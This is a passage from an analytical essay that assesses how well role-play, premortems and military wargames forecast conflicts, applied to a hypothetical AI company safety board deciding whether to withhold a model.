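Adding more groups makes a majority vote less accurate if each group is more likely to be wrong than right. If each group had a 40% chance of being right, the accuracy in the takeover case, most of 11 groups would be right only about a quarter of the time. Green's method still got that case right because the wrong groups split between the other options, so four out of ten was enough to come first.

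The bigger problem is the assumption that the groups are independent, because all the groups in a conflict read the same description. If its writer had left out a lender's power to call in a loan, no group would have considered it, and agreement among 11 groups would be little better evidence than one group's answer. In the extreme case, the description alone determines whether every group is right or wrong, so extra groups add nothing. Something like this seems to happen in Green's data. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 90% depending on the conflict, so the chance of success was not a steady 60%, and having more groups play the artists' protest would probably have made the wrong answer look more certain.

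Green estimated that an experienced person needs about 40 hours to write a description, and that each extra group of six students costs about as much as one hour of an expert's time. On those figures, a second description by a different writer costs about as much as 40 more groups, but it protects better against a mistake that all the groups share. Language models could make extra groups cheaper, though copies of one model may also share mistakes that don't come from the description.

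The less common outcomes of a role-play are also worth keeping. Armstrong describes an earlier study of a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. Most role-plays ended in agreement, but 42% ended with the contract cancelled, which is what happened in the real negotiation. Unaided forecasters had put the chance of cancellation at 12%. The most common role-play outcome was wrong, but the 42% figure would still have been a good reason to prepare for a cancellation. For a safety board, a walkout in four out of ten role-plays may matter more than the outcomes of the other six.

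### How far to trust these results

Role-players would be unlikely to beat game theorists in all eight conflicts by luck (Green puts the chance at 0.4%), so the ranking looks fairly solid. The 62% average is less certain. With only eight conflicts, the true average could lie anywhere from about 45% to 79% even if they were a random sample, and they were not, because Green and Armstrong chose them.

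The main criticism concerned the choice of conflicts. In comments published alongside the 2002 paper, Paul Goodwin and, separately, Ido Erev and colleagues suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. Green responded in 2005 with three new cases. He had looked for conflicts of the kinds game theorists had made predictions about, such as fights over shared resources and responses to a new competitor. The game theorists scored 39% on the new conflicts, up from 26% on the old ones, which supported the critics' suggestion, but the role-players scored 63% on the new ones.

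Erev, Roth and colleagues noted in a 2007 paper that a single well-chosen example can be enough to prove a theory's prediction false. By that standard, Green has refuted the idea that game theorists can forecast any conflict they are given. Establishing how often role-playing works requires a much broader sample.

Green may also have tested game theorists more than game theory, since he found no evidence that they had built formal models. Many of the experts he approached said they were too busy to take part. Another critic, Bolton, objected that designing a role-play itself takes some game theory, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a student's summary of the debate. This does not change anyone's score, but it is a fair point, because someone has to decide which parties to include and what each of them can do before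 the role-play begins.

The lists of options are a more serious limitation for a safety board. Every forecaster, including the role-players, saw the possible decisions in advance, and Green drew up most of the lists after the conflicts had ended. The lists therefore always included the real outcome, whereas OpenAI's directors had no such list in 2023. The experiments test prediction, but they don't test whether role-playing widens the range of decisions a board considers, which may be the benefit boards need most.

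Scoring also involved some judgement. For three of the eight conflicts, most of Green's raters thought that no option fully matched what had happened. In the pay-grade dispute, two or perhaps three of the four options were arguably partly right.

Armstrong's 2002 review defended the study on most counts. He argued that its biases favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered and had their names attached to the results, while many of the students just happened to be in class that day. He also removed the remaining conflicts one at a time, and role-playing still did better each time. But Armstrong was hardly neutral. He and his colleagues had collected three-quarters of the role-play forecasts in the paper he was reviewing, although most of those concerned Panalba, which the later averages leave out. He also recounts that he expected reviewers to reject the paper, so he got the editor's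 permission to tell Green that the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to any substantive concerns.

All of this makes independent replication more important, though it doesn't make the results wrong. No such replication appears to exist. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, his reply to the commentators, Green (2002) stood by his conclusion and invited game theorists to repeat the work. Armstrong had asked game theorists to suggest real cases and received no answer. *Wisdom of group forecasts* (2012), the nearest experiment by other researchers, tested role-playing in groups that forecast sales, where there is no opponent to predict. More than twenty years on, the case for role-playing as a forecasting method still rests on work by Green, Armstrong and their collaborators. Their results justify trying the method, particularly since the usual alternative, reading and thinking,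 did so poorly in the same tests, but they don't justify telling a board that a role-play has a 62% chance of being right about the board's own dispute.

### A company that ignored its own role-play

An accurate forecast is also useless to people who don't believe it. In 1996 the New Zealand government moved part of its electricity monopoly into a new company, Contact Energy, and in 1999 it split the rest into three companies. Contact wanted to know how these new rivals would behave in the wholesale market, so it had its own executives play the rivals' managers in a series of trading simulations.

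Once in role, the executives traded in ways that contradicted their own beliefs about how companies in that market should and would behave. They trusted those beliefs and ignored the result. Contact then turned to game theory, but Toby Stevenson, its general manager for electricity trading, told Green in December 2000 that it was "no help at all". By his account, the role-play "had already foretold the future", but the company realized this only after it had suffered harm.

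This is one manager's recollection, and companies whose role-plays turned out wrong have less reason to tell the story. But the executives' reaction was probably typical. Before giving talks on forecasting, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people, including academics, students and professional mediators, how accurate they expected each method to be. The median expected accuracy was 50% for game theorists and 40% for students acting out the dispute. Contact's executives also distrusted role-playing, although they had more reason than most to reconsider, since they were the people whose simulated behaviour they found so implausible.

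## Does a premortem find the failures that matter?

A board that cannot find people to play the other parties can still hold a premortem among its own members in an afternoon. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions, described the method for project teams in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007):

1. The leader briefs the group on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly.
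3. For a few minutes everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep quiet about.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until they have recorded them all.
5. After the meeting, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Staff at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, began using premortems soon after Klein's article appeared and added some rules, according to *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 paper by EFCOG, an association of US energy department contractors. Participants must write in silence, sometimes for 20 minutes. The organisers try to include a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. The group then works out a response to each risk, and each member votes for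 the three risks that worry them most.

Klein assumes failure mainly because people keep their doubts to themselves. Colleagues get on best at the start of a project, and McKinsey Quarterly notes that raising problems then can seem disloyal. Once the leader has declared the plan a failure, the task is to find fault with it, and a person who spots a flaw looks clever. McDermott (2023) recalls a class in which Klein gave the audience time to read the day's agenda and then asked for comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed that the order of events was odd.

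In one of Klein's cases, a man who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting said during the premortem that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops that military planners used in the field. The developers had already written a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. A premortem is good at drawing out what participants already know but haven't said, which is different from knowing what people outside the room will do.

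The other reason is that people asked what might go wrong can dismiss a possibility as unlikely and move on, but if they are told that the plan did go wrong, they have to work backwards to what caused it. Psychologists call this prospective hindsight, and the best-known statistic about premortems comes from research on it.

### What the 30% figure measures

As Collins points out in *The premortem*, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington's 1989 study varied whether people imagined that an event had certainly happened or considered that it might happen. People who treated the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it, but the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. Klein was therefore wrong to write that they had found that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

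So a director who would have listed ten reasons for failure might list 13. The extra three could include a staff revolt, or they could all repeat in different words that the timetable was tight. The longer list is more likely to include the real cause only if the extra reasons differ from those already on it.

Others have repeated the mistake. EFCOG, citing Klein's article, tells its members that a premortem improves the ability to identify risks by up to 30%. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) drops the word "correctly" but still describes a 30% gain in ability. A board member who reads either could reasonably conclude that a premortem makes people 30% better at foreseeing trouble, which the 1989 experiment did not measure.

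### Confidence falls, and can come back

The best-supported effect of a premortem is to make people less sure of their plan. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Each student did a premortem, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a general critique, or was in a control group. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list.

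The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group. This is a mild concern for boards, because directors who leave the meeting with a list of remedies may feel reassured even though nobody has checked whether the remedies would work.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott repeated the comparison with 53 students, using a plan for dealing with a security breach at their university. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than students who imagined that it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no detectable difference between doing the premortem alone and doing it in a group. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the result gives a board no reason against having directors write their lists separately.

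Klein helped run the flu study and Veinott worked on both, but researchers with no stake in the method have also found the drop in confidence, as described below. The drop is useful if the board started out too confident, though there are quicker ways to reduce overconfidence. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of national security officials, two minutes of training reduced it significantly.

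For a safety board, the drop can also favor one option over the other. A premortem on withholding a model produces a list of reasons withholding it would end badly, and a hesitant board could take that list as an argument for release. The obvious precaution is to hold a premortem on releasing the model as well, with the same people and the same amount of time.

### Are the reasons any good?

The closest thing to a test of whether premortems find the failures that matter is Gallop's doctoral dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which compared them with ordinary brainstorming. The participants were 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, working in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to upgrade a torpedo so that it could explode near its target as well as on contact. Senior academics scored every risk for creativity and plausibility without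 knowing which method had produced it. The premortem teams found more risks that scored highly on both.

Gallop had based the plan on a real project, in which some serious problems had surprised the planners. The academics could therefore check which teams had thought of those problems, and the premortem teams did better at this too. This is evidence that a premortem can turn up causes that matter. But it comes from one engineering project and only about ten teams per method. The project was also about a torpedo, which doesn't react to an announced plan as the people affected by a governance decision may.

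Auditors looking for fraud face a problem more like a board's, because people commit fraud on purpose and try to hide it. Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009), in *Impact of the Type of Audit Team Discussions*, studied 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, reports that those who did a premortem thought of more and better possible frauds than those who brainstormed. This result may not carry over to boards, because auditors have seen many frauds, while few directors have seen even one revolt against a board.

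The largest workplace record of premortems is the one EFCOG compiled at Savannah River. Staff identified 1,232 risks in 39 premortems, an average of 32 in each session of about three hours. Nineteen of the projects then had a more systematic review, which examined each part of the work in turn. Of the 425 risks on those projects' final registers, 313 (74%) came from the premortem and 112 from the later review.

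The premortems found 74% of the listed risks in an afternoon, which EFCOG presents as a success. Staff put 19% of those risks in the two most serious categories, and the later reviews found major and minor risks in about the same proportions. If 19% of the 112 risks found later were also serious, the premortems found about 59 serious risks and missed about 21. The paper doesn't track which risks came true, so the 74% is a share of the risks staff eventually thought of. The premortems could have found a quite different share of the problems that actually occurred.

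People usually miss a lot when they list things from memory. *A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) describes an experiment in which business students listed everything that mattered to them in choosing a summer internship. The students then saw a longer list compiled from other people's answers and ticked an average of 15 items as relevant, but they had thought of only about half of those themselves. After directors have written their own reasons, the chair could similarly hand out a list of counter-moves from past disputes, such as Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's entire staff, and ask which ones they had missed. Handing it out earlier would probably influence what they wrote.

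There is less evidence on whether premortems lead to better results. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 officer cadets at Michigan Technological University tackled six outdoor challenges in small teams. They used a short premortem for three challenges and their usual way of checking a plan for the other three. With the premortem, they made better plans and fewer mistakes, and were less likely to get stuck on one approach. The challenges took no longer overall with the premortem than without it.

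It is unclear how much of that benefit depends on assuming failure. *Tackling upcoming projects* (Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues, 2023) tested a more optimistic exercise on 119 teams of three who had to solve puzzles against the clock. Some of the teams first discussed what result they wanted, what might help or hinder them, and how they would proceed. The results suggested that this improved both performance and communication. So some of the benefit of a premortem may come from simply discussing the plan. But the cadets' usual method presumably included some discussion too, which suggests that imagining failure adds something.

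### Blaming other people

The main criticism of premortems comes from *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022). In three studies and a pilot, 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they could solve. Some imagined that they had done badly and gave at least two reasons. Depending on the study, others imagined doing well, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine an outcome.

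Imagining failure made people less confident, as in the earlier experiments. It also led them to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, rather than their own skill or effort. The contrast was clearest with people who had imagined success. When everyone could improve their results, for instance by doing research or revising a prediction, those who had done a premortem were no more likely to do so.

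At first sight, a safety board could benefit from a premortem that turns directors' attention to staff, lenders and ministries. The managers whom Montgomery and colleagues studied thought mostly about internal matters, which seems to be the mistake boards are most prone to. Some of Klein's examples involve causes outside the team's control. One executive imagined that an environmental project had failed because the chief executive retired and interest waned, and another that a government agency had changed its policies. Both events were worth preparing for.

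Blaming a failure on an outside cause does harm when it ends the discussion. In a premortem, OpenAI's directors could have correctly written that Microsoft would side with Sam Altman, and then put it down to bad luck. That reason becomes useful only when someone asks what the board was about to do that made siding with him so easy, such as giving Microsoft no warning. Employees' behaviour also depends a great deal on what a board announces, so it shouldn't be put down to bad luck either.

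It is also uncertain how far the finding applies to boards. Gandhi and colleagues studied individuals predicting sports results or their own performance, and a person betting on a basketball game doesn't control the result. Directors meeting as a group might challenge each other's excuses, or they might all find it comfortable to blame the chief executive. I would expect them to blame him if they already distrust him.

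### A premortem on withholding a model

The invented safety committee is considering withholding a finished model for three months. To begin the premortem, the chair tells the five members that the three months are over and the decision was a disaster. In this scenario, the company released the model after 19 days, two committee members have resigned, and a third of the safety researchers have left. The members write down reasons in silence for ten minutes, then take turns reading them out. For each reason, the chair asks what the committee did to make it possible.

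| Reason a member gave | The committee's own part in it | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers signed an open letter because they thought we had misread the tests | We gave no reasons | Publish a summary of the test results with the announcement |
| The cloud company held back its next loan | None of us knew that a payment was due in six weeks | Read the loan agreement and talk to the lender first |
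| The chief executive told the ministry that the model was safe | We left him to brief the ministry alone | Brief the ministry on the same day as the staff |
| A rival released a similar model and the delay looked pointless | We never said what the delay was for | Decide now which test results would end it |
| Two of us wanted to give in by the second week | We had not agreed how much damage we would accept | Settle that before the vote |

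The middle column is meant to counter the tendency that Gandhi and colleagues found. Without it, the first four rows would be complaints about other people. The committee would then repeat the exercise for the opposite decision, imagining that it had let the release go ahead and that the model had caused serious harm within three months.

### What role-play adds, and what it leaves out

Nobody in that meeting had any reason to defeat the committee's new plan. If the committee talks to the lender first, the person playing the lender in a role-play might call the chief executive the same evening, giving him two days to rally the staff before the announcement. A premortem can list the lender and the chief executive as separate dangers and still miss that dealing with one makes the other worse. The members could hold another premortem on the revised plan, but they would again be imagining everyone's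 responses themselves.

People are bad at forecasting what the other side will do by thinking about its position, as Green and Armstrong found when they tested such forecasts. A premortem asks directors for much the same thinking, so the failures it lists are better treated as things to check than as a forecast. It also gives no odds, because the chair has declared the failure certain before anyone starts writing. Repeated role-plays give at least a rough estimate of how often a walkout happens. None of the experiments described here compared the two methods directly, so this comparison rests on how they work and on separate results.

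A premortem can find failures that a role-play misses. The organiser of a role-play decides in advance which parties to include, whereas a director doing a premortem can name anyone, including a rival company that the organiser overlooked. The director can also raise failures that involve no opponent, such as a safety test that turns out to have been faulty. The last row of the table would probably never come up if students or consultants played the committee, because they would not know which directors had private doubts.

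A premortem is also easier to keep secret than a wargame. OpenAI's four directors could have held one in 2023, before dismissing Sam Altman, without telling anyone else. They would still have depended on Ilya Sutskever's mistaken view of the staff, but he would have been asked to assume that the dismissal had failed and explain how, rather than to predict whether the staff would revolt.

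## How well have military wargames foreseen events?

Kesten Green could report that his role-players were right 62% of the time because he counted every group and knew how each dispute had ended. Armed forces have played wargames for far longer, with umpires, several turns and professional players, but nobody has kept a comparable record of how often their games were right. Most arguments about how well wargames foresee events rely on a few famous games, and the popular accounts of those games are often partly wrong.

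### Two navies rehearse the Pacific war

Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College repeatedly played out a naval war against Japan to learn how the United States could win it. In the early games, the American fleet tended to sail straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines, and it arrived too weak to win. By the mid-1930s, the navy planned to seize islands as bases along the way, which is roughly how it later fought. The games probably helped to change the plan, but planners in Washington were working on the same problem, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the games.

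Navy Matters' *War Games* (2013) quotes Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet during the Second World War, as saying that so many people had played out the war in games, in so many ways, that nothing surprised the navy except the kamikaze attacks near the end. In Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nimitz Diary Unveils Naval War College Legacy of Learning*, the historian Craig Symonds relays a milder version, that players had anticipated everything else "at some level". Even that overstates what the games foresaw, since American officers had not expected Japanese torpedoes to travel as far as they did, or their own to fail so often.

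Nimitz was describing how widely the games ranged, not how well they predicted. An event with a 5% chance of turning up in any one game has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of turning up at least once in 100 games. Officers who play for twenty years will therefore see nearly everything that later happens, but they will also see much that never does, and they can't tell beforehand which is which. Covering that much takes many games, and a safety board might manage two or three. The kamikazes also suggest that repetition has limits. The players at Newport were nearly all American officers, and they might not have thought of suicide attacks even in another hundred games.

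Japan's Combined Fleet used a wargame to answer a narrower question, whether its plan to capture Midway Atoll and destroy the American carriers would work. Senior commanders played out the plan aboard the battleship Yamato from 1 to 4 May 1942, a month before the battle. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, chief of staff to the fleet's commander, Admiral Yamamoto, was the chief umpire.

In the best-known incident, from Japan's wargame of the Midway operation, American bombers attacked the Japanese carriers and an umpire's dice roll gave nine hits, enough to sink Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which saved Akagi but not Kaga, though Kaga reappeared in a later game about New Caledonia and Fiji. In the real battle, American aircraft sank both ships and the other two Japanese carriers. U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) blames umpires who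 did not want to offend their superiors. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway* gives a different account, in which the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Nimitz later did and the umpire ruled it impossible.

In *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (Naval War College Museum, 2021), museum curator Rob Doane questions the usual moral of Japan's Midway wargame. The bombers in the game flew from Midway. In the battle, B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the Japanese carriers from high altitude, all of which missed, and dive bombers from the American carriers did the damage. So Ugaki's ruling on that attack was reasonable, even though the carriers were in great danger. The story also depends on a single witness, the pilot Fuchida Mitsuo, who published it nine years later. Fuchida got other important facts about Midway wrong and falsely claimed to have attended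 Japan's surrender.

In *Improving Operational Wargaming*, Hanson (2016) criticizes the Japanese umpires more harshly, but he accepts that an umpire may sometimes overturn a result to correct a gross error or to let the players reach another legitimate aim of the game. The umpire must then record the original result and the reason for changing it. By that standard, Ugaki could fairly have cancelled the hits if he had then asked what other kind of aircraft might have scored them.

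The commanders took some account of the games. Someone asked what the carriers would do if American ships appeared while their aircraft were away attacking Midway, and Yamamoto told the carrier commander, Nagumo, to keep half his aircraft armed against ships. On the morning of the battle, with no American ships in sight, Nagumo ordered his crews to rearm those aircraft for a second strike on the island. A scout plane then found the American fleet. The discussion had led to a sensible precaution against this danger, but Nagumo abandoned it under pressure.

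### Warnings about Vietnam and Iraq

In 1964 the Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency used the Sigma games to examine whether escalating military pressure, including bombing, would make North Vietnam stop supporting the war in the South. The first game, Sigma I-64, ran from 6 to 9 April with three teams of about 15 people each, according to the Hoover Institution's *Sigma I-64 Final Report*. Players in the series included National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy and Air Force General Curtis LeMay.

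Bombing did not work in the games. An article in War on the Rocks quotes the 1964 game director's view that North Vietnam could probably absorb any air attacks and commando raids South Vietnam could carry out, and keep up its own pressure. This was a less direct forecast of the results of the later American bombing than people tend to assume, because South Vietnam's forces were much weaker. The final report on Sigma I-64 added that the strategy seemed to need strong support from the public and Congress.

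The United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam in March 1965 and landed marines at Da Nang the same month. North Vietnam kept fighting, and American public support for the war fell. The Hoover Institution says there is "little evidence" that the games influenced policy.

One reason may be that the main finding came largely from the umpires. Sigma I-64 used free adjudication, in which umpires rely on judgement instead of fixed rules. In 1966, the American team was still arguing with the umpires about what bombing could achieve. The umpires turned out to be right, but a general who believed in bombing could play for four days and finish thinking only that they had been unfair. The Hoover Institution also credits the games with predicting the dates of the bombing campaign and the Da Nang landing. A matching date is weak evidence of foresight, because organisers usually decide how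 much time passes between moves.

Desert Crossing, held in 1999, dealt with Iraq after Saddam Hussein. General Anthony Zinni, who led Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, had a plan to defeat Saddam's army but none for rebuilding the country. According to the Hoover Institution, more than 70 officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies discussed a draft plan on 28–30 June. The event was a seminar, closer to a tabletop exercise, though people usually call it a wargame.

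*Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006) summarises the participants' after-action report. They warned that rivals would compete for power, that Iraq could fragment along religious or ethnic lines, and that disagreements over the country's future would complicate an American exit. Some groups expected widespread bloodshed. Much of this happened after the 2003 invasion. According to a book review in Middle East Quarterly, planners in 2003 had also expected sectarian violence, but not an insurgency aimed mainly at coalition troops.

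Participants in Desert Crossing assumed a force of 400,000 troops and still expected serious trouble in Iraq, though the game has a reputation for predicting that Iraq would need that many. Thomas Blanton, whose archive published the records, concluded in Lawrence Journal-World's *’99 war game predicted invasion issues* that Iraq would have become a failed state even with 400,000 troops. The scenario also differed from what happened. A Horse of Peas' *Desert Crossing* (2007) points out that it mostly concerned events inside Iraq that might draw the Americans in, rather than an invasion they had chosen.

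Zinni took the findings to the State Department and other agencies and asked them to help plan the reconstruction. By his account they were "not interested", so he started planning without them. He retired in 2000. As the invasion approached, he called his old headquarters and told the staff to revisit Desert Crossing, but they had never heard of it. Zinni was a well-known critic of the war when he told this story in 2004, but it is plausible, because most participants had come from other agencies and military staff change jobs every few years. A safety board whose directors serve short terms could forget a wargame's findings in the same way.

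### How the organisers refloated a fleet

US Joint Forces Command ran the wargame Millennium Challenge 2002 to assess "rapid decisive operations", the theory that better information and precise weapons would let American forces win quickly. The exercise cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people. General Buck Kernan, who led the command, promised "free play" and said the opposing side could win. That side, called Red, represented a Gulf state resembling Iraq or Iran. Kernan chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, to lead it.

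After Red received an ultimatum that amounted to a demand for surrender, Van Riper decided to strike first. His forces fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats loaded with explosives rammed the American fleet. He sent his most sensitive orders by courier so that the Americans could not intercept them. According to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, sank within about ten minutes. The organisers then returned most of the ships to the exercise.

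Popular accounts of Millennium Challenge 2002 say that senior officers simply refused to accept defeat. The best primary record is Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. Van Riper writes that a retired naval officer checked the damage and learned that the software had stopped American ships from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. The officer removed every hit by those missiles, and the losses fell by only one ship. The umpires still ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship. According to Van Riper, they had worked backwards from the minimum number of ships the Americans needed to continue.

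Kernan wanted them to continue because real paratroopers and marines were waiting to practise a forced landing and were available for only 36 hours. Zenko defends the restart on those grounds. It also had some value as a lesson, since the American commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, used what he had learned to fend off later attacks.

The restrictions on Red are harder to defend, although the organisers had a reason for most of them. In his report, Van Riper gives those reasons and his view of how much each restriction weakened the test.

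| What Red could not do, or had to do | Reason the organisers gave | Damage to the test, in Van Riper's view |
|---|---|---|
| Start no major attack at night | Too few staff to run the game around the clock | Significant |
| Leave American forces alone as they arrived, before play began | The Americans could not adjust their orders in that period | Moderate |
| Shoot down no American transport aircraft carrying the deployment | The computer tracking the deployment was short of memory and could not be stopped | Moderate to significant |
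| Use no chemical weapons | Out of character for Red's commander; later, that the American response was too highly classified for the exercise | Significant |
| Surrender two of four disputed islands | To let the Americans plan an attack on the other two | Moderate alone, very significant combined with other scripting |

None of these reasons was about helping the Americans to win, and a busy organiser could have accepted each in good faith. Together, the decisions they justified left Red unable to do much. From 29 July the organisers also bypassed Van Riper and sent orders to Red's forces themselves, and he stepped down as commander six days into the exercise. Joint Forces Command then announced that every major concept had passed. In its final report, released about ten years later, the command conceded that scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory", blue being the American side.

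Van Riper was a biased witness, since he distrusted the theory before the game began and set out to discredit it. The rule that Red could not interfere with the American build-up may even have helped him, because it meant the fleet was already inside the Gulf and within range when play started. In a real crisis, an admiral who had just issued an ultimatum might have kept his carrier further away.

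The United States invaded Iraq eight months later, and nobody attacked its fleet with swarms of speedboats, so the war never tested the game's most famous result. Jones argues in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that Van Riper's report foreshadowed the challenges American forces would face in Iraq. Cheap weapons did cause heavy losses on land, but that claim is much less specific than saying a carrier group would sink in ten minutes.

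Bell seems to have learned the most. He called the game a "eureka" moment and later set up at least 20 red teams, groups whose job is to think like the enemy. Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior officers at Joint Forces Command and never got a response.

### Why nobody can calculate an accuracy rate

Even one of these games is hard to score. The Midway game could count as a success because two carriers that sank in it also sank in the real battle, or as a failure because the bombers that sank them in the game hit nothing in the real battle. Green's short lists of options mostly avoided this problem, but a wargame produces hundreds of events, and anyone who reads the record afterwards can pick out the ones that came true.

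People also choose which games to remember after they know what happened. Desert Crossing became famous because Iraq fell into disorder. If another seminar in 1999 warned of a civil war that never came, no journalist had a reason to look for it. Secrecy shrinks the sample further. Jones, for example, requested Van Riper's report in 2013 and waited 11 years for it.

The Pentagon struggles to keep track of its own games. *Defense Analysis* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined wargaming from 2017 to 2021. Different parts of the Pentagon stored their records in systems that did not share data, and organisers did not tell one another about upcoming games. None of the five military services had standard training or qualifications for the people who ran wargames. The Pentagon agreed with all ten of GAO's recommendations.

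By GAO's latest count, the Pentagon has carried out three of GAO's ten recommendations, all on training in the Navy, Air Force and Space Force. The Navy now has formal qualifications for game directors, developers and analysts, and in 2026 the Naval War College created a two-week introductory course. The other seven recommendations remain open, including all those on sharing data and using outside contractors, and as of December 2025 the Pentagon had sent GAO no update on them. None of the ten would require anyone to compare a game with later events, so the Pentagon could carry them all out and still not know how often its players are right.

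Even with better records, it would be hard to judge how well a game foresaw events, because a good game changes the plan it tests. If American admirals kept their carriers away from speedboats because of Millennium Challenge, the disaster would not happen and the game would look wrong. It is just as easy to credit a game with a later success. During the American operation against Iran in March 2026, people argued online about Millennium Challenge again, and HotAir's opinion piece *America Lost an Infamous Wargame to Iran. That's Why We're Winning Now* (2026) attributed the operation's success to the earlier defeat. Checking that claim would require knowing what the navy would have done if Van Riper had never sunk its ships in the game.

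### What wargamers claim, and who can bend a game

Many specialists don't claim that wargames predict. Phillip Pournelle, a retired naval officer who designs them, told a conference that a single well-designed game predicts "'a' future, not 'the' future", as Seapower (2023) reported. Thomas Schelling, the economist who ran crisis games for American officials in the early 1960s, made the best-known case for wargames when he wrote that no one, however careful or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent can think of some of those things, as Van Riper did when he launched missiles from commercial ships. This argument supports using wargames to widen the range of possibilities planners consider, though players can miss things too, as they did with the kamikazes.

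Peter Perla and Ed McGrady, in *Why Wargaming Works* (2011), put more weight on experience. Players live through a story that their own decisions helped shape, so its lessons stay with them more than a briefing's do. Bell's reaction to losing his fleet fits this account. Perla and McGrady also warn that players can absorb a false lesson just as deeply. For example, after a lender bankrupts the company in a game, its chief executive may remember the loss but forget that the umpire invented the lender and the terms of the loan.

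*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), by Robert Carel Rubel, who taught at the Naval War College, argues that a game can indicate that something is possible, given its scenario, rules and players, but can't prove that it will happen. Analysts have to work out whether a result came from the problem being studied or from a simplification in the game's design. In the invented game about withholding a model, a walkout would deserve more attention if it began with the staff players' own fears than if it began with the umpire's ruling that six in ten researchers had signed the letter.

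Stephen Downes-Martin, also of the Naval War College, is more worried about the umpires. He argues in *Adjudication* (2013) that when nobody has reliable rules for what follows from a move, the umpires are effectively players, and analysts should study their decisions too. In the Sigma games, for example, the umpires' opinion of bombing mattered more than any move a team made.

In *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor* (2014), Downes-Martin describes how people with power over the wargamers can distort a game without meaning to, for instance by choosing a question that avoids the weak part of a plan. Ugaki was judging his own superior's plan, and Kernan needed a landing to go ahead. If an AI developer's management paid for an exercise and chose the umpire, a ruling that the staff would accept a dismissal after a few days of grumbling would deserve the same suspicion. So would a ruling that the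 whole workforce would revolt, if the sponsor was a board member who opposed the dismissal.

### Turning wargames into experiments

Some researchers play the same game many times instead of asking whether a single game came true. Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider make the case for this method in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022). A researcher gives many groups the same scenario, changes one feature for some of them, and compares what they do. Unlike survey respondents, players have to argue with colleagues and deal with the consequences of their moves. But games are expensive, the samples are small, and a persuasive player or an inconsistent umpire can affect the result.

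Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer used this approach in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), a game with 580 players about a crisis between nuclear powers. They varied whether a team could hack the other side's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. Overconfidence encouraged players who could hack the other side to attack its nuclear forces more aggressively. This was a greater danger than fear of being hacked, which did not push players into using nuclear weapons first. By comparing games played under different conditions, the researchers could see which feature of the situation changed players' behaviour, whereas they would have learned very little from a single game, whether it ended in a nuclear strike or a ceasefire.

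Andrew Reddie and colleagues proposed going further in *Next-generation wargames* (2018). They had built an online game in which three players run countries, some with nuclear weapons, and the organisers vary which weapons are available. Online games can reach far more people than fit in a conference room, and software applies the same rules to everyone, which avoids inconsistent umpiring. But as with Green's written descriptions, any mistakes the designers make affect every group.

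A safety board could borrow the basic design on a small scale. If six groups play a scenario in which a model is withheld, three can receive a public explanation from the committee and three can receive none. Six groups are too few to measure the explanation's effect, but the board might see whether the staff players mention its absence.

Large samples usually consist of students and members of the public, so it matters whether they behave like the officials they represent. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the two groups responded more alike than political scientists tend to assume. That is encouraging, but people who give similar answers alone might still play differently in a group.

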